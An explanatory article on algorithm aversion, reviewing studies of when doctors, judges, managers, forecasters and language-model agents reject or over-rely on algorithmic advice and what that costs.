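De Véricourt and Gurkan also considered a decision maker who gives an algorithm's errors too much weight, which can make the problem worse. If the doctor feels that one error cancels ten correct predictions instead of six, the nine-to-one record she sees while overruling a better algorithm will no longer restore her confidence, and she will become certain that it is worse. The same overreaction protects her from the worse algorithm in the 70% case, because its roughly nine correct alarms per false one would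 no longer win her trust either. Whether overreacting is harmful therefore depends on how common the condition is as well as on how good the algorithm is.

### Correcting for the missing cases

The failure disappears if the doctor also learns from the cases she can't check. In the 20% case, a better algorithm raises an alarm for 260 patients in 1,000 and a worse one for 320, so she could tell them apart by counting alarms over a few hundred patients. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that a decision maker who uses all of this information correctly always learns the truth eventually. By their formula, the doctor in the example would learn the truth even if she gave the unchecked cases only slightly more than 54% of the weight they deserve. In practice, an algorithm could also raise fewer alarms because it misses more cancers, and she would need other evidence to rule that out.

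Learning every patient's true diagnosis would also solve the problem, but a hospital can't biopsy everyone. It could follow up a random 5% of the patients whom the algorithm cleared, for instance with a later scan, and count each one 20 times when estimating the algorithm's accuracy. In the example, that is 37 extra checks per 1,000 patients. The estimate would be noisy at first, since the hospital would find only about one missed cancer among those 37, but it would not be skewed against the algorithm.

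No experiment seems to have tested the model directly, so it is unclear how often real supervisors waver this way. The model assumes the doctor knows her own accuracy, which many people don't, and that she ignores the unchecked cases. People may instead fill in the missing outcomes with what they expect. If the doctor assumed every patient she sent home was healthy, she would credit the better algorithm with 920 correct predictions and 80 errors, and her confidence in it would grow. In the 70% case, the same assumption would make the worse algorithm look even better than it does from its alarms alone. A good test would give two groups the same algorithm, show one group every outcome and the other only the outcomes of cases they acted on, and ask both how accurate it was.

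### Persistent rejection with every outcome visible

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) describes a rock-paper-scissors experiment in which players saw every outcome. Even so, once they started rejecting the algorithm's advice, they tended to continue. The algorithm had done well in an online programming contest, and the researchers had trained it on about 10,000 rounds against people. It looked for patterns in the opponent's moves, such as repeating a winning choice. In a preliminary stage, it beat about 60% of the 176 participants over 50 rounds.

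In the main stage, 88 participants played 50 rounds with the algorithm's advice against people who didn't have it. In each round they made a first choice, saw the advice and could then switch. They could then see from the opponent's move what their first choice and the advice would each have earned. When the advice contradicted their first choice, they rejected it about half the time. The table shows how often they rejected such advice in the next round.

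| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Win** | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| **Draw** | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| **Loss** | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Players who had followed the advice treated a draw as less encouraging than a win, but those who had rejected it were just as likely to reject it again after either result.

These percentages exaggerate how far one rejection leads to another, because some players rejected most advice and others hardly any. Gill and colleagues also compared each player's decisions with other decisions by the same player. In that comparison, the odds of rejecting the next advice after a draw were about 2.6 times as high if the player had rejected the last advice as if he had followed it, compared with about ten times as high in the table. Most of the pattern in the table seems to come from differences between players, but a real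 tendency to keep rejecting advice remains.

Losing did not always stop players from rejecting the algorithm's advice. After players rejected advice, lost, and saw that it would have won, they were no more likely to reject the next advice than after following advice to a draw. But when the rejected advice would have turned the loss into a draw, the odds that they would reject the next advice were about 1.6 times as high as after following advice to a draw. Gill and colleagues suggest that players who are reluctant to follow the algorithm need a lot of evidence to change their behaviour, and that players were stricter with the algorithm than with themselves.

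Players tended to reject the advice more often later in the game if it would have lost more of the first 20 rounds (a correlation of 0.31), and less often if it would have won more of them (−0.26). The half of players who rejected more advice scored worse than their opponents, while the other half scored better. The difference between the two halves' rejection rates grew during the game.

Always following the advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. At the stakes in the experiment, that was worth about nine cents per paid round. A player would need more than 1,000 rounds to detect so small an advantage reliably, and these players had 50, so it would be unfair to call them stubborn for rejecting the advice. The findings also may not carry over to other settings. When participants played against a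 copy of the algorithm instead of a person, they rejected more advice overall, and losing after following it no longer made them more likely to reject the next advice.

### When an early exit can correct itself

A person's ability to discover that she abandoned an algorithm too early depends first on whether she sees outcomes regardless of what she does. A shop manager who ignores a sales forecast will still see how many notebooks customers want to buy, unless she runs out. A traveller who ignores a weather forecast will still find out whether it rains. Psychologists call this full feedback, and it makes every decision she takes without the algorithm a chance to test it.

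With selective feedback, people see the outcome only if they take a particular action. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend while awaiting trial only if it releases him. A loan officer who lends against an algorithm's advice will therefore find out whether she was right. If she refuses a loan that it recommended, she probably never will, so a cautious officer can refuse good applicants for years without seeing any sign of a mistake.

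To tell whether dropping an algorithm was a mistake, people need to know what it would have advised as well as what happened. After the shop manager cancels her forecasting software, she still sees her sales, but she no longer has the software's forecasts to compare with her own. If she has kept the data, she can get those forecasts later by running the software on past weeks. If she instead keeps the software running as a shadow trial, she can compare the forecasts right away.

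Someone also has to track how well both the algorithm and the person perform. Sloane, Donkin and Newell ran three experiments in which people knew an algorithm's accuracy and received summaries of their own performance. Participants mostly ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and relied on it when the task was hard, which is a sensible way to use an algorithm of known accuracy. Having more opportunities to learn about the algorithm led them to rely on it more and to experiment with and check its recommendations.

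Without a score, people may judge an algorithm by whether it agrees with them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI contradicted something people were almost sure of and they barely changed their minds. On the next task, they adjusted their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Most of this gap seems to come from something other than a loss of trust, such as some people rarely changing their minds about anything. After adjusting for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the drop was only 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

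People who keep using an algorithm don't necessarily learn how good it is either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people who started by using AI for simple tasks became more likely to use it again, though experience did not make them significantly better at judging how much effort it saved. Those who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than those who worked alone and reported more effort, yet both groups said they had chosen the faster method. Slower workers may have been more likely to choose AI, so AI may not account for all of the seven seconds. A person who does a task one way doesn't see how long the other way would have taken, so people who give up AI and people who keep it can both go on believing they chose well. They could find out which way is faster by timing a few tasks each way.

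## What overriding has cost or gained in practice

To measure the effect of overriding an algorithm, researchers need similar cases in which someone followed its advice. The best way to get them is to choose at random where to honour people's overrides and where to ignore them.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a trial at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's algorithm used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store, and it flagged slow sellers for removal. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the algorithm's recommendations in a random selection of stores and the buyers' decisions in others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

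Stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable overall. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for new products, and the whole loss came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains that a new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its dealer handles the repairs and buys parts straight from the manufacturer, so suppliers know what is selling before a retailer does, and the buyers talked to suppliers constantly.

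Suppose new products earn 5% of the profit in a store that follows the algorithm. A 23% gain on them raises total profit by about 1.2%, so the other products must lose about 7.3% of their profit for the total to fall by 5.77%. A retailer could keep the gain and avoid the loss by letting its buyers override the algorithm only for new products.

### Estimating what nobody saw

Trials like this are rare. Employers and courts usually let people override an algorithm and record only what happened next. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) faced this problem in *Discretion in Hiring*, their study of 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in a questionnaire, and an algorithm based on earlier workers' answers and performance rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they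 liked. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training, so firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. After a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then measured how often each manager hired against the ratings:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of jobs

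Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have counted as six, the most possible, so her exception rate is two out of six, or one third. The average rate was 22%. People hired by managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher stayed about 6% less time, or six fewer days for a worker who would otherwise have stayed 99.

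These managers may have had bad luck rather than bad judgment. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks the same as one who ignored them. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. This comes close to showing how long rejected applicants would have stayed, though only for people who were still available later. Managers also did not seem to be trading shorter stays for better work, because exceptions did not raise output per hour at the six firms that reported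 it.

The missing outcomes matter even more in bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points score based on age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detaining about 16% of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

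A lenient judge sees more misconduct because she releases more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at her own release rate. Each judge had detained some defendants the algorithm would have released, and the comparison depends on how they would have behaved if released. Assumptions alone can't settle this, because 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained defendant would have behaved well, and none did if every one would have offended.

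The court's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random, which let the researchers compare judges. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as the algorithm would. The researchers repeated this at many cut-off scores and found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, but other ways of extending it gave similar results, as did counting only violent offences or only missed court dates.

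### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Individual judges' results varied widely around the bail average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike in its data. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They detained more low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, with no detectable improvement in misconduct.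 So the extra facts are useful only to someone who can tell which of them are predictive. All of the judges received the same kind of report, and most would have done better to ignore the extra facts in it.

The size and direction of a change also help predict whether it will be useful. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Statistical software made each forecast, which staff could change. Actual sales later showed which version was closer. The food company's staff changed 91% of the forecasts. At the drug company, managers spent about 80 hours a month in meetings about its forecasts.

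At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large change takes nerve, so forecasters make one only when they have good information, such as news of a lost customer or a promotion. If so, making small changes larger would not improve them, and forecasters would do better to leave them out.

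Lowering a forecast helped much more often than raising it. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as when someone raises a forecast of 600 to 650 and sales come to 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, and calculate that without any increases the staff's changes would have cut the average error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. Part of that gap comes from measuring error as a percentage of sales. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any amount, which makes increases look worse. This doesn't explain why so many increases were in the wrong direction.

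When the retailer's staff increased forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would keep the shop from running out, which they also called a forecast, rather than predicting sales. Someone who expects to sell 500 and stocks 550 hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The company had never worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for, so nobody could say whether the changes were good or bad.

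The better judges were no more experienced than the worse ones, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's advice to detain, perhaps to protect their reputations, but misconduct hardly changed.

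Poor feedback may explain why people learn so little from experience. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and a bail judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Forecasters do see the sales figures, but they can learn little from them unless they know why they changed a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record these reasons, but none of the companies they observed did so effectively. None of these studies varied the feedback people received, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

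### Doctors and AI together

Medical trials can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by giving doctors and an AI the same written cases, whose correct answers the researchers already know. The usual starting point for such comparisons is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so their AI systems are several generations old.

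On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but worse than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the pair beat the human by 0.46 when the human was the stronger partner, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Comparing the pair with the better partner is a strict standard, because a hospital that has not tested its AI doesn't know which partner is stronger and may sensibly keep both.

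In a 2024 trial of 50 American physicians, access to a language model made almost no difference to diagnostic reasoning scores. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

Newer trials have found larger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians and an AI assessed cases independently. The AI then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and commented on each point. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, and showed about half the doctors suggestions from GPT-5. In *HeartAgent*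 (2026), two cardiologists worked through 100 hospital notes with and without a system built on Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model.

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everett and colleagues** (average accuracy) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| **Bentegeac and colleagues** (right diagnosis among the top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| ***HeartAgent*** (right diagnosis among the top three) | 65.0% | 77.3% | 59.7% |

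Clinicians did better with AI in all three studies, but assisted clinicians outperformed the AI alone only in the cardiology study, where clinicians were already better than the AI without assistance. That study had only two cardiologists, so it is weak evidence by itself, but its result fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. In the study by Everett and colleagues, the difference between assisted clinicians and the AI alone could be due to chance. The summary of disagreements may have helped, but the trial had no comparison group that used the same AI without it.

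More recent work supports the 2024 finding. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings, and in every one the assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, physicians improved substantially with the model's help but did not reach its accuracy. AI now often outperforms people on written cases, which is when people's own judgment tends to lower the result.

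In the kidney trial, nearly all the lost accuracy came from doctors rejecting good advice rather than following bad advice. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and kept their wrong answer in 93. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong.

Doctors still have knowledge that the AI lacks. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those of either alone, because people and models make different errors. The doctors in the kidney trial may have had equally useful knowledge, but unlike the people in that study, they had to decide when to trust it over the AI's suggestion.

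Written cases probably make the AI look better than it would with real patients. They supply a tidy set of facts that lead to one diagnosis, while a real patient's record is incomplete and full of irrelevant details. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of clinical studies in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. A hospital can conclude from these trials that its doctors will probably reject a good deal of correct advice, but not that it should let the AI decide alone.

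### When using the AI made things worse

In some workplaces, people have done worse by using an AI's suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in January and February 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. All had been in the job for less than a year. About half, chosen at random, received an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send, edit or ignore the assistant's messages, and they used them in about a fifth of chats.

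On average, access to the assistant shortened the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back within three days with the same problem, probably because agents could still offer only the remedies that company rules allowed.

The effects varied widely with how well customers had rated the agents beforehand. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth. The top agents' customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the top agents worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly to the customer. Poor suggestions don't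 seem to explain the top agents' worse results, because the assistant identified problems about as consistently for them as for weak agents.

The size of these differences is doubtful. Four weeks of ratings partly reflect luck, so the lowest-rated agents would tend to improve anyway and the highest-rated to decline. Comparing agents with others in the same fifth who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the weakest agents' average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the 0.81 points attributed to the assistant, which would mean that almost none of the rise was the natural recovery one would expect. Luck is a less likely explanation for the slower replies and the returning customers, so it is still plausible that the assistant harmed the top agents' performance. They used it in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest agents. Counting only rejected suggestions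 would have made the top agents look averse to algorithms, although their reluctance probably protected their customers.

Experienced programmers had a similar problem in early 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a trial in which 16 highly experienced developers, working on code they knew deeply, were 19% slower when they could use AI tools. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to current tools, but the trial shows that good suggestions still have to save more time than they take to check. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists in which staff in two of three departments stopped considering an AI's recommendations because they found them too burdensome to work through.

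Investment advice can itself be harmful. When the chatbot in Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's experiment promoted the worse of two index funds, anyone who rejected its advice was better off.

### Adding up the cost of rejection

A simple sum covers both the harmful rejections and the useful ones:

cost of rejection = number of rejected recommendations × average loss on each

The average loss from rejecting advice is the result of following it minus the result of rejecting it, measured in correct decisions or money. The loss is negative when the advice would have made things worse. For the car-parts buyers, it was negative for new products and positive for the rest, so a single total would hide where their overrides helped.

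In the bail study, judges overrode about 6,800 recommendations. This led to about 750 extra people missing court or being arrested again, equal to 2.4% of the roughly 31,400 defendants released. The average loss was therefore about 0.11 cases of misconduct per override, or one for every nine overrides. This figure is rough because some judges overrode the algorithm only to release more or fewer people. Judges as a whole, though, released 83% of defendants, almost the same share as the algorithm recommended.

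Most organisations know how many recommendations their staff reject but not the average loss. Khosravi and Huo propose measuring it on a sample. The organisation picks some finished cases at random and has them done again, either by the AI alone or by a person without it. To get the most from a fixed budget, they make the chance of repeating a case proportional to

√(how unpredictable the missing result is / cost of repeating the case)

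If having a person redo a case costs 100 times as much as having the AI redo it, and the results are equally unpredictable, the person should redo a tenth as many cases as the AI. The organisation should also repeat more cases for whichever comparison is closer, then weight the repeated cases so that they represent all cases. This works for tasks such as diagnosis or programming, where someone can check a second answer, but it can't reveal what a detained defendant would have done if released.

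The kidney trial has figures for all three arrangements, so one can calculate what the doctors lost by rejecting advice and what they would have lost without the AI. Of the first answers, 69 were right, or 25.4% of the total, which implies about 272 responses. The AI alone was 19.6 percentage points more accurate than the assisted doctors, a difference of about 53 correct diagnoses. The doctors lost 93 correct diagnoses by keeping wrong answers when the AI was right, so they must have gained about 40 by being right when it was wrong. Over these 133 rejections, they lost an average of 0.4 correct diagnoses per rejection.

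Doctors working without the AI were right in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who had its help. On cases like these, a doctor who loses about 20 correct diagnoses in every 100 by rejecting too much of the AI's advice would lose about 40 by abandoning it altogether.

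## How language models choose between human and algorithmic advice

A language model may now be the one weighing an algorithm's advice. When a model works as an agent, it carries out a task over many steps by searching the web, running code or handing work to other models, and it may also receive a human expert's opinion. Like a person, it can reject good advice or follow bad advice.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether language models share people's aversion to algorithms. They measured both stated preferences (what someone reports when asked) and revealed preferences (what someone's choices imply). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the same distinction from economics to language models. For a model, both kinds of preference are patterns in the text it produces, and Bo and colleagues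 warn against treating them as attitudes the model holds.

The main experiments date from mid-2024 and cover eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo), Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku and Sonnet), Meta's Llama 3, and Meta's Llama 3.1.

### Ratings of trust

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Bo and colleagues gave the language models a version of the 2019 survey. For each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music, each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust an algorithm and a relevant human expert, such as a pilot for flying a plane. The prompt gave no information about how well either performed. Each model rated every task 100 times.

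All eight models rated humans higher than algorithms on average. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for the larger Llama 3. It averaged 21 points for the smaller models and 16 for the larger ones. Five models favoured the human on every task, whereas people in the original survey did so on 77% of tasks.

### Bets on a track record

To measure revealed preferences, Bo and colleagues adapted the 2015 experiments in which people tied their pay to a human's or an algorithm's forecasts. The six tasks were predicting student performance, airport traffic, heart disease, reoffending, romantic matches and film ratings. The prompt listed ten past cases with the human expert's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the outcome, and told the model to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm to predict the next case correctly. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other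 50%. The expert was more accurate in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that always bet on the more accurate predictor would have chosen each equally often.

The language models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks. For student performance, they bet on it 70% of the time. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35% of the time, and made no choice in the remaining cases.

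In January 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The table shows how often models bet on the better predictor, calculated from regressions the researchers fitted to the bets. Each wrong bet lowers the chance of a correct prediction from 90% to 50%, and the brackets show the resulting average loss in percentage points.

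| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller, 2024** | 31% (27 points lost) | 78% (9 points lost) |
| **Larger, 2024** | 68% (13 points lost) | 97% (1 point lost) |
| **Smaller, newer** | 93% (3 points lost) | 98% (1 point lost) |
| **Larger, newer** | 96% (1 point lost) | almost 100% (almost nothing lost) |

Most of the lost accuracy came from betting on a weak algorithm against a strong human. When the human was better, the smaller 2024 models did worse than chance. The smaller Llama 3 always bet on the algorithm when the task was to predict reoffending.

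In the 2015 experiments, 10 or 15 forecasts were weak evidence, but here the gap between the predictors was much wider. Suppose a decision maker knows that one predictor is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. If the human has been right nine times out of ten and the algorithm five, the evidence favours the human by 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. The models didn't know these accuracy rates, but only an extreme prior belief in algorithms would justify betting on the algorithm.

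The newer models still slightly favoured the algorithm in their bets, though this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their ratings had changed more than their bets. The average gap between their ratings of the human and the algorithm was close to zero for five of the six models and favoured algorithms for GPT-5. All six rated the algorithm above the human more often than below.

### Whether the ratings and the bets conflict

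On the six tasks that both experiments used, six of the eight 2024 models usually rated the human higher but usually bet on the algorithm. Claude 3 Sonnet leaned towards the algorithm in both experiments. The smaller Llama 3.1 leaned towards the human in both, though its bets looked close to random. A typical model rated the human higher 2.6 times as often as it bet on the human.

The ratings and the bets conflict less than they seem to, because the models were given track records only when they bet. Someone can trust cardiologists in general and still bet on an algorithm that has just been right nine times out of ten. But that doesn't explain bets on algorithms that were right half the time. The two experiments differed in both the question and the information provided, so they can't show which difference mattered. Asking for bets without a track record, and for ratings with one, would help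 settle this.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four other models yes-or-no questions and told them that a human expert had given one answer and a language model the opposite one, with no track record for either. The models changed their original answer in only 7% to 13% of cases, but 81% to 95% of those changes were to the expert's answer. This suggests that the track record, rather than having to choose, turned the 2024 models towards algorithms. The evidence is indirect because the models and the wording also differed.

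Models' ratings can also change while their decisions stay the same. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models an answer and varied its stated author. Models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another model. But in a matched test, they corrected every wrong answer under either label.

### Differences from the human experiments

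In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw the algorithm perform. Bo and colleagues showed every language model the records of both the human and the algorithm, so we can't tell from their study whether seeing an algorithm make errors makes a language model less likely to use it. The models also chose between a human and an algorithm, whereas most people in the 2015 study could bet on themselves, so overconfidence in their own ability can't explain the models' bets.

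In the 2015 study the algorithm was always better, so favouring it too much would have gone unnoticed. Bo and colleagues made the human better half the time, which let them detect reliance on a bad algorithm as well as rejection of a good one. But their $100 was fictional, and 100 replies from one model vary much less than the choices of 100 people.

### Training, wording and order

Human attitudes in the training text could explain the 2024 ratings, because the models tended to favour humans most on the tasks where people did. They don't explain the bets well, because the models' bets favoured algorithms. Bo and colleagues suggest that developers may have pushed models towards algorithms by building them to work with software tools. The newer ratings might reflect warmer public views of AI or better reasoning by the models. The study can't separate these causes because the researchers did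 not control how the models were trained.

The gap in trust between humans and algorithms grew when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent" and shrank when it described an expert algorithm, though models trusted humans more in both versions. Bajaj and Tiganj found that the word "experts" mattered more than whether the advisers were human. When a prompt said that nine experts had all given the same wrong answer to a reading question, models gave that answer 37% of the time, compared with 16% when it came from nine other language models. Without any advice, about 11% of their answers were wrong. Nine friends had about as little influence as nine language models. The 2024 ratings may therefore show a preference for expertise more than for humans.

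The wording of the betting prompt may also have influenced the choice. The published example begins "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", which could suggest that the person asking expects the algorithm to do well. Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms instead of an algorithm and a human, and found no consistent preference, so the layout of the records probably didn't cause the bias. But without a human option, this check can't separate the possible effects of the word "algorithm", the mention of an expert and the statement that the person asking had built the algorithm.

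The order of the predictors can't explain the average lean towards algorithms, because the researchers randomised it. But order could hide a bias. Satla and Nagaraj asked Grok 3 to pick any of four meaningless labels, and it chose the first one listed all 50 times. A model that did this in the betting task would bet on humans and algorithms equally often, so it would look unbiased even though it had ignored the records. Another model, Cohere Command, picked the label "RV" 47 times out of 48, wherever it appeared. A similar preference for a particular label might explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred "Algorithm ELeyT" to "Algorithm g31XK" in the check with two algorithms, a result Bo and colleagues attributed to chance.

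### Keeping a tool that has failed

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Function Calling* that agents seldom give up after one failed tool call. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,106 tasks in which tools timed out, changed their output format or failed in other ways, but the agent could still reach the right answer. After the first failed call, agents tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped in fewer than 12%. In 48.6% of the runs that failed, the agent made further tool calls that didn't help, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer.

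Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary, so the agent needs to know what went wrong. On a sample of 200 tasks, a short hint about the fault after a failed attempt raised the success rate by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points. Ten extra rounds without a hint raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

Even agents that recognise a useless tool may keep using it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool and made it return irrelevant paragraphs. When asked about each result separately, the models called 97% to 100% of them useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

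To check whether agents were responding to the failures or just to the passing of time, the researchers compared different histories at the same step:

contrast = chance of answering after only useless results − chance of answering when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful

An agent that stops because a tool keeps failing should have a positive contrast, but the four open-weight models had contrasts between −0.11 and −0.02. An earlier useful result lowers the contrast because it is also a good reason to answer. A further analysis accounted for this and still found that additional useless results didn't make the three smaller models more likely to stop.

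A stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. Enforcing the rule with a program that forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row worked better. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50% to 60% across six settings, including ones where the tool recovered or never failed. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, stopped to some extent in response to the evidence. Enforcing the rule still raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when the tool was broken, but its gain across all six settings was not significant.

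Some agents made the opposite mistake and gave up on the tool too soon. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was permanently broken, compared with 11% with the mode off. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

### Believable errors

Models find it harder to reject a tool when its errors are plausible. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put believable mistakes into tool results and tested 14 models on questions they could answer correctly without the tool. The models adopted the mistake 56% of the time with web search, 27% with another model's summary of a document and 34% with a program that ran code. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted it 33% to 40% of the time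 with web search.

Some deference to search results is reasonable because models need them to update their knowledge, but the models also deferred on facts that never change. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading altered search results.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misleading search results harm a language model's answers, compared with having no evidence. On a 100-point scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 66 with good search results, 53 with none and 3 with persistently misleading ones, so it would have done far better to abandon the misleading tool. However, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 22 without any evidence and 39 when it received a misleading result early on but could get good ones later, so abandoning the tool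 after the first bad result would have been premature.

### Settling on one adviser too soon

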